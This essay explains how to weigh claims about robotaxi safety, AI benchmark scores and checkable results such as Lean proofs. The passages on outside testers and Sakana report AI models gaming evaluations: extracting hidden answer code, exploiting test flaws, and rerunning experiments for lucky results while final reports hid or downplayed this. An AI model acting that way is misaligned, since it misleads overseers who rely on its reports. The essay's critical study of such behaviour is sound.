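### Tesla's 380,000 miles

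On Tesla's earnings call of July 22, 2026, the company's AI chief said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). Suppose first that "notable" means serious enough for a police report. Human drivers have 4.06 such crashes per million miles, or 1.54 per 380,000 miles. If crashes happen at random, a fleet that crashed as often as people would have none over that distance 21% of the time (e^(−1.54)). A fleet as good as Waymo's would have none 61% of the time, and one that crashed twice as often as people would have none 5% of the time.

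Even on its most favorable reading, the statement is decent evidence that the system isn't terrible, but weak evidence that it drives better than humans. The statement is about three times as likely to be true of a Waymo-like fleet as of a human-level one.

The rule of three, used for trials without a failure, also works for miles. After m miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below 3/m, because at that rate the chance of no crash is e^(−3), or about 5%. For 380,000 miles the limit is 7.9 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Tesla would have needed about 740,000 miles without a reportable crash to claim, on this evidence alone, that it was better than human drivers.

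But Tesla did not define "notable". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of the company, counts 24 driverless robotaxi crashes in the federal data: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least six happened before the earnings call, so "zero notable incidents" did not mean zero crashes, though they may all have been trivial. Outsiders could have checked a statement such as "six crashes, none with an injury", if that was the case.

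The newsletter's headline goes further than its data. The newsletter puts Tesla's driverless mileage at nearly 2 million through September, which makes about 12 reported crashes per million miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 4.06 repeats the mistake that would have made Waymo look worse than people, because the human rate counts only crashes serious enough for a police report. If about a third of Tesla's 24 crashes were that serious, its rate was roughly human. If 22% were, the share IIHS found under the old rule, Tesla did better than people, and if half were, it did worse. The new rule filters out more minor crashes, so the right share is probably above 22%, but nobody has published it.

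The driverless cars had about nine crashes in roughly their first 400,000 miles and 15 in about the next 1.5 million. Their crash rate fell, so the totals also don't support the newsletter's statement that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles, at least for these cars.

The comparison with Waymo is less favorable to Tesla. Waymo's 7.4 crashes per million miles came from a period when companies had to report almost any contact, while Tesla's 12 comes from a period with a higher reporting threshold. IIHS had already removed parking-lot incidents and non-crashes from Waymo's figure, and cutting Tesla's by a similar share, about a quarter, leaves 9 per million. With only 24 crashes, chance could account for the remaining difference. But the higher threshold would have lowered Tesla's figure, so Tesla's cars probably still have more crashes per mile than Waymo's.

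Motorhead also found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since the company began removing its in-car monitors in January 2026. Two of the five reports showed this only in the narrative, not in the field for operator type. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, had noted one such collision in July. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote driver at the wheel. Remote driving hardly affects how to read a crash rate, because the passenger is in the same crash whoever is steering, but it matters a good deal for the claim that the car drives itself. Four of the five narratives describe a car that had stopped or could not go on alone.

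Crash counts without mileage are the weakest criticism. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covers eight crashes in the two months after the Cybercab service began. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report, adds that the four crashes in driverless taxi service happened at about 8 km/h or less, and that both injury crashes happened in high-speed tests with a test driver aboard. Eight crashes could be alarming or unremarkable depending on how far the cars drove, and neither headline gives that distance.

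### Ten million miles and the driver-assistance reports

Tesla's reported mileage rose quickly after July. On September 3 the company announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari pointed out that this total may include supervised rides and testing done before paid rides began.

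The change of adjective is a reason to be careful. If the driverless total was about 2 million miles at the end of September, an all-driverless 10 million would require 8 million more in two months. Each of the roughly 1,300 cars on the crowd-sourced tracker would have had to average about 100 driverless miles a day for the whole period, although the fleet was still growing. The 10 million therefore very probably includes a large supervised share. It is a good measure of how much the service has grown, but not a sound basis for calculating a driverless crash rate.

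Tesla publishes regular safety reports on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in customers' cars, and it advertises about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. The claim is based on far more miles than any robotaxi fleet has driven, so luck doesn't explain the difference. Because it describes a person and a system driving together, it is a fair answer to a customer who asks whether the feature is safe to use as directed. Like any supervised record, though, it is weak evidence of how the car would drive alone.

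The roads differ too. According to Motorhead, highways still make up 58% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, and highway miles produce fewer crashes than city miles. The city share rose from 36% to 42% in a year. The newsletter counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway with Tesla's driver assistance from January to September, up 186%, and 536 on highways, up 160%. It argues that miles per collision are falling even in Tesla's own reports. More city driving would cause some decline without any change in the software, but only a small one. If cities were three times as dangerous per mile as highways, the shift would raise the overall crash rate by 7%.

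### Why deaths take so many miles

Supporters often claim that driverless cars will save lives, and skeptics point to individual deaths. In the areas and years of the IIHS study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles driven. This rate is higher than the national rate of deaths per mile because two drivers in one fatal crash count twice. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

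A company with no fatal crashes would need to drive 136 million miles before the rule of three put its fatal crash rate below the human one. A perfect record is unlikely to last that long, because a speeding drunk driver can hit even a stopped robotaxi. If a fleet's true rate were half the human rate, it would need to drive about 900 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing statistically that its rate is lower. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 20 fatal crashes and the fleet about 10. Tesla's driverless fleet has driven 2 million miles, so it would need more than 400 times its current total.

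Waymo, to its credit, says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo has had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, and the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The combined category is much more informative because human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes. It is reasonable to expect that a car with a twentieth as many serious crashes also has fewer fatal ones, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

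Deaths in customers' Teslas are a separate dispute. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, accuses the company of obscuring fatal crashes that occurred while its driver assistance was in use. Even a complete list would have to be compared with miles driven, like any other crash count, and would need some way to separate the system's errors from the supervising driver's.

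Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars don't make the usual deadly human mistakes, such as speeding and driving drunk. But a set of crashes caused by humans can't include mistakes that only a machine would make, such as dragging a pedestrian, as a Cruise car did in 2023.

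## Benchmark scores and outside tests

No one has to report language models' mistakes the way robotaxi companies have to report crashes to a regulator, so the closest thing to a public record is the benchmark score, usually the share of tasks a model got right. Most published scores are accurate, but people usually go wrong when they use a score to make a claim about what the model can do.

### What the test covers

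*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Whether they match is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score. For example, a high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can work as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

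The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In the benchmark's original trial in 2023, people who had or were working toward a doctorate in the subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and half an hour per question. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the guide, looks at the AI company Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 4.5, where a GPQA score of 87% is the evidence for "graduate-level reasoning". In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, she imagines other people using the same score to decide whether the model can write a research paper or help with high school homework.

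The score supports these claims to different degrees. Homework is mostly easier questions of the same kind, so a model that does well on GPQA can probably do it, at least in the three sciences. Writing a paper involves choosing a question, gathering data and noticing mistakes, and GPQA tests none of these. Reuel doubts even the claim about reasoning, because a model can sometimes pick the right option by recall or elimination. She may be too strict, since many of the questions take several steps, but nobody can tell from the score how many right answers came from recall or elimination. A claim that goes beyond its test may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

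Small differences between scores also mean little. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A model that gets 85% of such questions right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 80% to 90% on a particular set of 198. Scores also vary with the settings of the testing software. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% for this reason.

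Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, reran GPQA Diamond and compared its results with the scores developers had reported. Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch got 84.8%. The French company Mistral had reported 48.6% for one of its models, and Epoch got 51.3%. Chance could easily explain both gaps, so the companies appear to have reported these scores honestly.

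### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on much of the public internet, so the training data can include a test's questions or answers. This contamination can raise a model's score without anyone intending it. If a model has memorized a share c of the questions and can solve a share s of the others, it scores c + (1 − c)s. For example, a model that has memorized 30% of the questions and can solve half of the others scores 65%.

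Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for benchmark questions, but they can write new ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote about 1,200 problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Many of the leading models did about as well as on GSM8K. Contamination had therefore raised some models' scores, but it did not explain why the best models were ahead.

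A developer can also have a benchmark's questions because it paid for them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, after complaints that contributors had not known about the funding, Epoch said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch also said it was holding back some of the material for independent checks.

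Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but readers in December who assumed that the test was secret gave the score too much weight. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems. The December chart had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a setting that used less computing power. A year after the first announcement, OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5.2, so its models did eventually reach the claimed level. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* gives outsiders another reason to doubt the earlier scores.

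### Old scores for rivals

A launch table usually compares the new model with its competitors, and the company that made the new model picks the competitors' figures. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, its table showed the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on every one of these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 in Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and college subjects) | 86.8% | 86.4% |
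| GPQA | 50.4% | 35.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9% | 67% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.1% | 52.9% |

Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), traced the GPT-4 figures to OpenAI's March 2023 launch post. By the time Claude 3 came out, OpenAI offered a better version, GPT-4 Turbo. A footnote in Anthropic's report mentioned that Microsoft researchers had published higher GPT-4 scores. Chan read their code and found that they had used GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan still thought, from using the models, that Claude 3 was slightly better. Readers' conclusion was roughly right, but the gap was much smaller than the table suggested.

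Two months later, OpenAI published a table in which GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU. GPT-4o had been prompted to reason step by step, while the other models in the table had answered directly. Tested the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%. The caption mentioned GPT-4o's prompt, so a careful reader could have asked whether the other models had been prompted the same way.

### Choosing the best of many variants

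Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. On its scale, a 17-point lead means people prefer the higher-ranked model about 52% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few large companies had been testing many unreleased variants and could choose which score to make public. To count the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. Google had 10 private variants in that period, and Meta had 27 just before it released its Llama 4 models.

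The researchers then submitted the same model twice themselves, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Luck ordinarily produces gaps of this size, and a company with enough entries can exploit it. If 27 identical variants each had this margin of error, the best of them would score about 22 points above their true level on average. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and at least part of that gap was probably real.

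Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. But anyone could repeat the experiment with identical models. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that companies were free to submit as many models as they liked, so one company's extra tests were not unfair to another. It added that scores for models the public cannot use would make no sense. It also objected that the variants differ in quality, so a company that picks the best one is picking a better model, which is a fair reason not to treat the whole advantage as luck. The simplest remedy would be to base the published score only on votes cast after the company has chosen a variant.

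When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, good enough for second place. A note with the chart described the tested model as an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Anyone who read the note therefore had reason to ignore the ranking on launch day. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. When the downloadable version entered the rankings a few days later, it placed around 32nd.

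### Scores nobody could reproduce

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software startup HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, calling it the best openly available model in the world and saying it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark he had tested. Because the model was free to download, outsiders could check his claims within days. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it did no better on MMLU than Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model of the same size. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but new uploads didn't reproduce his results either, and he apologized for getting ahead of himself.

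Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, reported in October that a bug in his testing code had inflated two of the scores. The corrected figures were about 71% on MATH, down from 79.7%, and about 95% on GSM8K, down from 99.2%.

The GSM8K score was a reason for doubt from the first day. Zhang pointed out soon after the launch that more than 1% of the benchmark's own answers were probably wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly would therefore score below 99%, so a higher score suggests either that the model has learned the answer key or that the scoring is faulty.

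### Scores that are too low

Testers can also make a model look weaker than it is. The software around a model, called a scaffold, gives it tools and instructions and passes its output back to it. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Grading software can also mark correct answers wrong. In one benchmark Stanford HAI describes, the right answer was "$5" and the program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

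Companies have least reason to correct such errors when a low score suits them. They want high scores in a launch table, but low ones in a safety report, where they argue that a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples from safety reports. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

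The number of attempts matters as much as the scaffold. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, based on one attempt, then published 0.72 after recalculating with several attempts. Eight independent attempts with a 15% success rate each would produce about the same increase. The lower score is the better guide for a user who has to rely on a single answer, and the higher one is better for a user who can easily recognize a good answer among several.

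A failed test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, as the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo and software flaws showed. A failure is stronger evidence if the testers described their scaffold, allowed several attempts and read the transcripts to find out why the model failed. If they report only a low score, an outsider should hardly change their estimate of the model's ability.

### Outside testers

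Outside testers have no stake in how well a model does, and they can test every company's models under the same conditions. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results.

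Time horizon estimates work only while some tasks are still too hard for the model. If a model solves nearly everything, the results show that its limit lies beyond the longest tasks but not how far beyond. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this had nearly happened by March 2026. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks, and that the human times for many of them are guesses because nobody has timed a person doing them. In a note that month, METR (2026) reported that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the Opus 4.6 figure by 40%. The high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate, so the drop doesn't suggest contamination, but it shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

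Models have also begun to cheat on the tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the result depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model exploited bugs or broke the rules. An outsider who saw only a final figure would not have known this. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

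In November METR published a new set of tasks, many of them much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. They also say in the post's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that a program can still check the answers to the long tasks, but can't check much professional work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

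A time horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a company can hand over any 27-hour job. METR (2026) had warned in January that time horizons differ widely between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because he converted his benchmark figures from another index. But even if he overstates the gap tenfold, the benchmark horizon is still three or four times as long as the companies' internal one.

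In October 2026, Epoch AI tested models on research whose result it already knew. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. The models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

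Both models wrote reports that suggested they had succeeded. When they got stuck, they had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, much as a developer can do on a leaderboard by testing 27 private variants. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone with only the final reports would have believed the claims. Epoch could correct the claims because it could compare the reports with the transcripts and the original paper.

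Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, and Owen and Bye attributed most of it to memory because the model had searched the starting code for the human method's abbreviated name. A test like this becomes unreliable once developers train models on more recent data, so Epoch will need a new paper for each round.

Outside groups can also check the benchmarks themselves, but they often can't reach a conclusion. In the latest eight reviews reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and could not find enough information to decide on the other four.

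### From 8% to 74.2%

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen quickly, and the rise is hard to interpret. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected about 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in many fields. When they published the benchmark in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

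The starting score of 8% was artificially low because the organizers tested each proposed question on the leading models of the time and rejected it if the models got it right. A skeptic who cited the score as a measure of how little models knew about science was misreading it. Fable 5.2 also had tools, which the early models did not.

A perfect model would not score 100% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), because some of the official answers are wrong. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. If a tenth of all the answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%. The organizers have since released a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

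The rise in scores is far too large to come from tools or noise, and models are now very good at hard questions with short, definite answers. The organizers wrote at the start that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own, and METR's and Epoch's results from this fall support this.

### What to ask about a launch table

A reader with nothing but the launch document can't find out how many variants the company tried or what was in the training data, but can usually answer these questions:

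- Which model got the score? A label such as "experimental" or "preview" may mean that customers will get something else.
- Did every model in the table have the same tools, number of attempts and prompts? If only one column had tools, it isn't a comparison of models.
- Which version of each rival is in the table, and when did it come out?
- How many questions is the lead? On 198 questions, 91% against 88% is a difference of six answers. If two models were equally good, a given one of them would come out at least that far ahead about one time in six.
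- Which benchmarks were in the company's previous launch table and are missing from this one? The company has probably run them.
- Who wrote the questions, who paid for them and who ran the test?
- Does the sentence above the table describe the test? If the sentence is "a scientist in your pocket" and the table shows GPQA, the company has shown that the model usually picks the right answer to a difficult multiple-choice question in biology, physics or chemistry.

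## Results anyone can check: proofs, code and computations

Readers of the test scores a company publishes when it launches a model have to trust whoever ran the tests. Some claims need much less trust because the claimant also publishes something that anyone can check. If a company says its model has found the two prime factors of a huge number and publishes them, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. But this checks only the result, and companies usually claim more than that about their models.

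### Easy to check, hard to find

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that the security company RSA published as a challenge, without its factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it with Claude's help on September 19, 2026. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors, which takes a laptop well under a second. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* uses factoring as its example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, a property that online encryption relies on.

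Multiplying the factors to get RSA-896 proves that Weis had them, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. PostQuantum.com reports that AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, so this was skilled engineering rather than a new way to factor numbers. Weis also said that many organizations with large fleets of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. That is a plausible extrapolation, but his factors can't confirm it, because RSA-896 has only 896 bits and, by the usual formula for the best known method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computing.

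In October, Anthropic solved an old puzzle about the origin of 160-bit numbers called seeds. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography derive their curves from these seeds. The National Security Agency had supplied them without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. People searching for their origin had followed an NSA employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, and that an internal Claude model worked this out in under half an hour. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

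Undisclosed failed attempts hardly matter here, though they can destroy the value of a video as evidence. A wrong explanation has about one chance in 10⁴⁸ of producing a given 160-bit seed, so even after a trillion trillion wrong guesses, the chance of a lucky match would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Reproducing the seeds therefore establishes where they came from. It also makes a backdoor much less plausible, though someone could in principle have restarted the generator until it gave a curve they liked. The half-hour figure comes from Anthropic, and Valsorda's check can't confirm it.

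### When the company writes the test

Published code is also easy to check, but only if the test is sound. In February 2025 the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes programs for Nvidia chips. Sakana said the programs ran common AI operations 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. Programmers on X reran the published code and found problems almost immediately. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large speed-up. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which should have made the company suspicious.

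Sakana admitted within days that its system had found a flaw in the company's test. The flaw was in how the test handled memory, and it let some programs avoid the check that their answers were correct. The system had been searching for any program that would pass, whether the program was fast or exploited a flaw. The more candidates such a system tries, the more likely it is to find a flaw if there is one. A speed-up of 100 times over code that experts have tuned for years should have seemed unlikely from the start.

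### How a proof checker moves trust

Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, gives mathematicians a stricter and more public test. An author writes a proof in Lean, and software expands it into elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from facts it has already accepted. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the kernel as trusted and the proofs it checks as untrusted. A proof can therefore come from a professor or from an AI model that guesses, because the kernel rejects wrong steps from either.

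The reader no longer has to trust the author, but still relies on the kernel, the formal statement of the theorem and the axioms the proof assumes.

Errors in a theorem's statement are the easiest to miss. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The obvious two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip would do no harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A more harmful slip would be to require n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, because the theorem would then cover no cases and its proof would be trivial.

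A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in about 38 of the 290 (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, also covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced.

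Extra assumptions are easier to find, because a single Lean command lists every axiom behind a proof, and gaps the author has marked as unfinished appear there too. If someone added the theorem itself as an axiom and then proved it in one line, that axiom would be in the list. Most proofs use only three standard axioms, which are also accepted in ordinary mathematics.

Lean's *Comparator* can automate much of the comparison between the claimed result and what was proved. The skeptic supplies a file containing the statement without a proof, and the claimant supplies another with the proof. The program checks that the claimant has proved the same statement, that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. The skeptic still has to make sure that the statement in the first file correctly expresses the claim.

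The kernel can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Lean's developers, who say that Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a kernel bug on July 28 and that they pushed a fix an hour after his report. According to Lean (2026), the bug could also fool Comparator. A second kernel, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda. Such a proof requires deliberate trickery, so an honest mistake is very unlikely to get past several kernels.

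Outsiders can do all this quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted his checks of Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day it was announced (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof, one in 28 minutes and the other in just over three minutes. The proof used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, so Anthropic could not have worded it to suit its proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, but he published the files and commands so that others could repeat them. Doing so takes about 100 GB of memory, more than most laptops have.

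A checked theorem can still come with a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof without mentioning the error it had fixed. They also found differences between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper needs four extra derivatives and the code needs five. The difference matters to someone who wants to reuse that lemma, but much less to someone asking whether the AI can prove the theorem, because the Lean version proves it.

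### The Erdős problems

A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, catalogs on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before, and had advanced several others. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's site listed as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

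The objections came within hours, and a colleague of Weil's who had also promoted the result deleted his post the next day, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies. Weil's post disappeared too. This happened quickly largely because the claim was worded to concern specific problems in a public list, and the list's maintainer could look them up. The mathematics GPT-5 had found was correct, so checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake. The model had shown that it was good at searching the literature, which Bloom called useful and impressive.

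Other people soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and a friend believed was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported solutions to four problems on the list and old, forgotten solutions to nine more. So about 70% of these 13 problems had already been solved. That is a sensible starting estimate of how likely it is that an AI's solution to an obscure problem is not the first.

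But Barreto and his friend solved another problem that January, and nobody could find an earlier solution. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had worked on it, so a forgotten solution was very unlikely. Nine of them commented on the proof in a companion paper.

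### VP ≠ VNP and Yang–Mills

By November 2026, AI systems were producing new proofs of famous conjectures, and Lean had checked them before release. Leslie Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a 50 × 50 table in roughly 125,000 steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about a million billion. Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size.

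Anthropic published a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on November 23, and OpenAI published another about four hours later (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and its Lean code is about 73,000 lines (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes that the two proofs use similar techniques and that their verification in Lean goes well beyond what a journal would demand (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs give different lower bounds on the number of steps. Anthropic's grows like 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's like 2 to the power (log n)^(5/4). Both grow faster than any fixed power of n, which is enough to prove the conjecture.

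VP ≠ VNP is easy to confuse with P ≠ NP, the much more famous conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, explains the difference in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The new theorem doesn't rule out fast programs for the permanent, let alone for NP problems, because ordinary computers can do things with zeros and ones that circuits of additions and multiplications may not be able to do. Aaronson raised his probability that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

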